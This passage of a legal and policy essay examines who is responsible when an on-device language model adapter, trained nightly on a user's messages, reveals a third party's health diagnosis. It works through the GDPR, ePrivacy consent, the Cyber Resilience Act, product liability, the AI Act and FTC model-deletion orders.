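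The argument for low risk is weaker when the attacker is a malicious app. Such an app could include an open model, but it would have to deliver several gigabytes to each phone, which users or the app store might notice. A built-in model removes that obstacle. The app could use it to write scam messages tailored to the user's contacts, and no company would see the prompts. Comparing two sets of weights misses this risk, which comes from the model already being installed on so many devices. Vendors can reduce the risk with filters in the operating system and limits on how often an app may call the model, neither of which requires tamper-resistant weights.

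The first premise also fails for some fine-tuned models. No open model can replace one that a company trained on rare and dangerous technical data, so a developer with such a model should assume that someone will eventually remove its refusals, and should decide whether to ship it with that in mind. A personal adapter is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but no open model contains the same information about its user. Its risk should therefore be compared with that of a phone that has no adapter, and the added risk falls on the user and the people they write to.

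## Who is legally responsible for a model on a user's device

Suppose a messaging app suggests whole replies, using a base model from the platform vendor and an adapter trained by the app's developer. Every night, the app trains the adapter further on the user's messages. In one of those messages, a friend, Maria, wrote that she has epilepsy. Months later, the user is planning a trip with one of Maria's colleagues, and the app suggests "Maria can't drive because of her epilepsy". The user sends it without reading to the end, and Maria's employer hears about it.

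Maria never installed the app, and no company received her message. Most of the rules that might help her are European, but they take effect at different times, and the last two in the table do not fully apply yet.

| EU law | Dates that matter here |
|---|---|
| ePrivacy Directive | Adopted in 2002; consent rule tightened in 2009 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
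| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Apply since 2 August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |

The EU is also revising the two privacy laws through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) forecasts for February 2027, so the existing privacy rules still apply. A separate part of the package, which postponed some AI Act deadlines, took effect in July.

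### Whether weights are personal data

The GDPR covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If the adapter's weights count as such information about Maria, she may have rights over the file itself. Otherwise, her rights cover only her original message and what the app writes about her.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, argues that language models store no personal data. A model splits the name Mia Müller into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record only how fragments tend to follow one another. In earlier court cases, personal data meant identifiers such as IP addresses and vehicle numbers, which point to a particular person or their property. The authority accepts that attackers have made fine-tuned models reproduce training data, but argues that the law should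 disregard such attacks because they take disproportionate effort, need the original data to check the results, and may be illegal.

The argument about fragments is too broad because it would also apply to a text file, which stores a message as numbers, none of which is about Maria by itself. The Hamburg authority answers a similar comparison with encryption by saying that no key restores a model's whole training set. That is true, but Maria is harmed if even one sentence comes out. The argument about effort fits a large model on a company's server better than an adapter on a phone, where an attacker may have all the weights. It also doesn't fit Maria's case, which involved no attack.

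The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, took a different view five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of anyone in the training data from the weights, or obtain it through prompts, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so they may expect more testing of a published model than of one that only a company's employees can reach. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks in that test.

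Some models can't be anonymous, such as the EDPB's example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. A personal adapter that learns to write like its user is very similar, so its weights are probably personal data about the user. Whether they are also personal data about Maria depends on whether anyone could realistically extract her diagnosis from them. A suggestion that reveals it to an ordinary user is strong evidence that someone could, unless the app had copied her old message into the prompt. In that case, the stored message would itself be personal data.

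The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person and asks, for each use of a model, whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter such a prompt. This test suits local models because the same adapter could be nearly harmless in an app that offers only a fixed list of replies, but revealing in one that completes any sentence. However, the EDPB also requires authorities to consider direct access to the model, and someone who has copied the file can use it without the app's restrictions.

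In 2025 the Commission proposed making the definition of personal data depend more on who holds the data, so that the same information could be personal for one company but not for another that cannot identify anyone from it. The European Data Protection Board and the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject this in a joint opinion (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Accounts of the Council's position conflict. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes the Council's definition as relative, while White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council kept the existing one. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) fits better with White's account, since it reported that a compromise text in May had already dropped the Commission's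 test. A relative definition would change little for the user, who knows who Maria is, but a developer that never sees the adapter could more easily argue that it is not personal data for that developer.

### Who is the controller

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The GDPR exempts users who process data for purely personal or household purposes, even though they may fit this definition.

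The EU's Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled that the exemption did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer who had written on a public web page that a colleague had injured her foot, because the page was available to an unlimited number of people. In 2014 the court also refused the exemption to a man whose home security camera filmed the street. A private message to one acquaintance is very different from both cases, so Maria's friend is probably exempt. The exemption might not apply if the friend used the app for work, and an employer that told its staff to use it could itself be a controller. National laws on privacy or confidentiality may apply to the friend even if the exemption does.

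The developer of the messaging app seems likely to be a controller for the training, alone or jointly with the user, even though the data stays on the phone. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching from door to door, the court held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. The developer decided to train on incoming messages, and it set the purpose of the training and the lifetime of the adapter. If training was also on by default, the user decided very little. The developer can argue that it only supplied a tool, like the maker of a word processor, and that all the processing took place on somebody else's phone. That argument would be stronger if the user had switched training on and chosen the conversations.

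No court appears to have decided who is legally responsible for a model trained on a phone. The closest official guidance may be the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on connected cars, which recommend processing data inside the car. The guidelines repeat a point from the GDPR's preamble that companies providing the means for household processing can still have duties. However, those duties apply only if the company is a controller or processes data for one. If the user is the only controller and is exempt, nobody has any duties to Maria under the GDPR.

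A platform vendor that supplies only the base model and the hardware to run it is probably not a controller of what the app learns. If the operating system trained the adapter, the vendor would be in the developer's position. The vendor is also responsible for any personal data in the base model. According to the EDPB, a company that deploys another's model containing personal data should make an appropriate check that the model was not developed unlawfully, for instance by finding out whether an authority or court has ruled against the model. The Hamburg DPA disagrees and holds that unlawful training does not affect whether using the model is lawful.

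If the developer is a controller, its legal problems begin on the first night of training, well before the leak. The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies, and the user can't consent on Maria's behalf. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment under which the prohibition can cover a whole set of data collected together if it contains one sensitive item. Almost anyone's message history contains at least one such item. White reports that the Council wants to allow some use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards, but this is not yet law.

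Maria could claim compensation, including for distress, from a controller that broke the rules, but she would have to prove the harm. If the developer and another controller were both responsible for that harm, she could claim the full amount from either.

### Erasing someone from the weights

If Maria asks the developer to erase her diagnosis, what the developer must erase depends on whether the weights contain personal data. On the Hamburg view, they don't, so she can demand erasure only from the app's inputs and outputs. A filter that blocks suggestions about her health might then be enough, without any change to the weights. If the weights do contain personal data, as is probably the case under the EDPB's test, the right to erasure can cover the adapter too.

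The developer has no copy of the adapter and does not know whose phone holds it. The GDPR does not require a controller to collect extra data only to identify people, but Maria can identify the phone's owner by naming her friend. She would then have to tell the developer about both her illness and her friendship to have a trace of them removed from the phone.

The developer would do better to build a deletion function into the app before release, which the GDPR's duty of data protection by design supports. Maria could then ask her friend to have the phone delete the old adapter and train a new one without her messages. The GDPR normally gives a controller a month to answer a request, far longer than a phone needs for this. The arrangement fails if the friend refuses. The developer could send an update that resets every user's adapter, but destroying a million people's adapters for one request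 would be hard to justify.

Authorities can order a controller to erase data and notify those who received it, unless notification is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Such an order is much more useful when the developer itself sent the adapter to users, because the developer may have an update system that reaches them.

### Consent to store a model

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires anyone who wants to store information on a user's device, or read information already there, to get the user's informed consent. Consent is not needed when the sole purpose is to transmit a communication, or when storage is strictly necessary for an online service that the user has explicitly requested. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2019 that the rule applies even if the information is not personal data, so it covers model weights whether or not they contain personal data.

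Hanff argues on That Privacy Guy that Chrome's automatic download of Gemini Nano directly breaks the law because the weights are information that Chrome stores on the user's computer without consent, and the browser works without them. He adds that Google breaks the GDPR by profiling the computer's hardware to decide whether it qualifies. When Google said that users can switch the model off, Hanff replied that the law requires people to opt in, not out, and called the installation a crime under Maltese law. No court has tested his claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Chrome 'silently' downloads 4GB AI model to your device without permission*.

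The wording of Article 5(3) favours Hanff on storage, because a setting that removes the model afterwards is not prior consent. But his reading is very broad. His log shows that Chrome unpacked a list of revoked security certificates at the same time as the model, also without asking, and few people would want a consent prompt for that. Google's best defence is probably that someone who chooses a browser has also asked for its protection against fraud. That might justify a small model for detecting scams, but it is a poor justification for a 4 GB model that also supports writing aids and any website that calls it.

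Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the Commission proposed moving part of this rule into the GDPR, but Rijo reports that the Council removed that change. The Council would keep the rule in the directive and list six purposes that need no consent. One of these, according to White, is ensuring the security of the user's device. If that became law, Google could rely on it for scam detection, but would still have to explain why the same file serves other purposes.

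The reply app is in a stronger position than Chrome because its user asked for suggestions and the app needs an adapter to provide them. It is less clear whether the app also needs to read years of messages, so the developer would be wise to ask the user. The directive gives Maria no say, because it protects the user of the phone and her message is on someone else's phone.

### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

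The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold or supplied commercially in the EU. It treats the developer of the reply app as the app's manufacturer and the platform vendor as the manufacturer of its own operating system. The Act places no duties on the user.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must handle security faults throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Security updates must be free and, where technically feasible, separate from new functions. Where automatic updates suit the product, they must be on by default, but users must be able to postpone them or easily opt out.

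That last requirement is difficult to meet for a language model. One new set of weights can both fix a security fault and change the model's other answers, and nobody can separate the two changes afterwards. Google might argue that separation is not feasible for Gemini Nano, and an authority might reply that Google could put more fixes in filters and adapters. The regulation also lets a software maker fix only the latest version if users can move to it without paying for the update or for changes to their equipment. Users can decline an update, but they have no general right to a secure copy of the older model they prefer.

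Maria's case fits these duties only in part. The regulation requires products to protect the confidentiality of stored data and let users permanently remove their data. An unencrypted adapter that another app can copy would clearly fail the confidentiality requirement. An unprompted suggestion may not count as a vulnerability, because the regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition would fit much better if someone learned to extract diagnoses by typing the start of a sentence. The developer would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker was actively using this method, a duty that already applies.

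For products already on the market before 11 December 2027, most of the new duties apply only if the manufacturer substantially modifies the product later, but the reporting duties apply regardless.

### Compensation for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, without proof of negligence. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or a server, and covers free apps if a business supplies them. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs products placed on the market earlier, such as a phone sold in November 2026.

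Anyone the product injures can claim, even someone like Maria who never used the app. The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. Its preamble states that an invasion of privacy does not by itself give rise to a claim. Maria could claim if the disclosure led to diagnosed depression, but for embarrassment or a lost promotion alone she would have to rely on the GDPR or national law.

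She would still have to show that the app was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. The developer therefore can't defend itself just by saying that the adapter was harmless when it left the server, because the developer designed the app to train on private messages. If the fault lay in the base model, its vendor might also be liable as the maker of a component. The user would normally owe nothing, because the directive places liability on manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain.

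A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from something within its control, either software or the lack of an update needed for safety. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control. But the preamble excuses a manufacturer that supplied a safety update the owner did not install.

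### Fine-tuning under the AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The platform vendor has these duties for its base model. Someone who fine-tunes such a model can also become a provider, but only for the modification.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a very high threshold for a company that fine-tunes a model to become a provider. As a rule, its fine-tuning must use more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. The guidelines treat 10²³ operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose, and for a model trained with that much computing, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²² operations. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment. If the reply app's developer trained an adapter for a model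 with 3 billion weights, using three passes over 5,000 examples of 500 fragments each, the training would take about 1.35 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly 1/250,000 of that threshold.

This spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of the risk to Maria, because fine-tuning on one person's messages takes very little computing and produces some of the most personal weights. The developer may have other duties as the provider of an AI system, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. It may also have stricter duties for uses that the Act classes as high-risk, though suggesting replies to friends is unlikely to be one of them. The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

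### Deletion orders in the United States

The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies largely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On That Privacy Guy, Hanff cites Section 5 against Google for removing the privacy wording from Chrome's settings.

The FTC has made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about facial recognition, to delete the models it had developed with their photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The reasoning is that a company should not keep the benefit of data it was not entitled to use.

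An order to delete a model works well when the company holds the only copy. The order binds the company and people acting with it, not each person who has downloaded a file. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to tell third parties to delete images from its facial recognition system and algorithms developed with those images. A company can pass such an instruction to business partners it knows, but not to strangers who have downloaded an adapter.

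Suppose the reply app's developer had trained its original adapter on customers' messages after promising not to. The developer could stop distributing the adapter, delete its own copies and send an update that removes the file from connected phones. But each phone has since trained that adapter further on its user's messages. An order to delete everything derived from the improper data would also destroy millions of personal adapters whose owners did nothing wrong, while sparing those adapters would leave traces of the customers' messages on all those phones. The FTC could require the developer to supply a clean adapter and let each phone retrain from it before deleting the old one. Maria's case would be harder to bring, since the developer never collected her message and may not have misled anyone.

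### Whether responsibility should follow control

People often argue that whoever controls a product should be liable for harm it causes, because that party can prevent the harm and liability gives it a reason to. EU product law partly works this way. Every row of the table except the last covers a commercial product placed on the market after both product laws apply in full.

| What the developer does after release | Liability for a safety fault that arises later | Duty to supply security updates |
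|---|---|---|
| Sends automatic updates | Yes, including for a missing safety update | Met, if users can opt out |
| Offers updates that users must install | Yes, but generally not if the owner ignored the necessary update | Met only where automatic updates do not suit the product |
| Gives up its ability to update | Usually none | Breached, if the support period is still running |
| Publishes the weights openly, outside any business activity | None | None |

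A developer that keeps control of updates takes on more liability, because it remains responsible for faults that arise after release. On its own, this gives companies an incentive to make their models impossible to fix. The Cyber Resilience Act removes much of that incentive by requiring several years of security updates, but some faults, such as an adapter recommending dangerous doses of a painkiller, may involve no security flaw and so fall outside that requirement.

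Giving up control of a model reduces a developer's liability only for what happens later. The developer is still liable for defects present at release, and it can't exclude this liability in its terms of use. Open publication is a narrow exception. A business that builds a freely published adapter into its own app becomes liable for the result.

Under the GDPR, control depends on deciding what the adapters on users' phones learn, rather than on being able to replace them. A developer can have either power without the other. If it gave up updates while the app went on training as it had designed, it might still be a controller. The main effect would be to make Maria's request for erasure harder to fulfil.

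A fairer version of the principle would hold each party responsible for what it could have prevented while it had the power to do so, and for any decision to give up that power. A developer that releases weights it can never recall should have to take more care before release. The user could have read the message before sending it, and the vendor could have given the app a protected place to store its adapter. But the developer's decision to train on what other people had written mattered most to Maria, and the developer made that decision before the app was on any phone.
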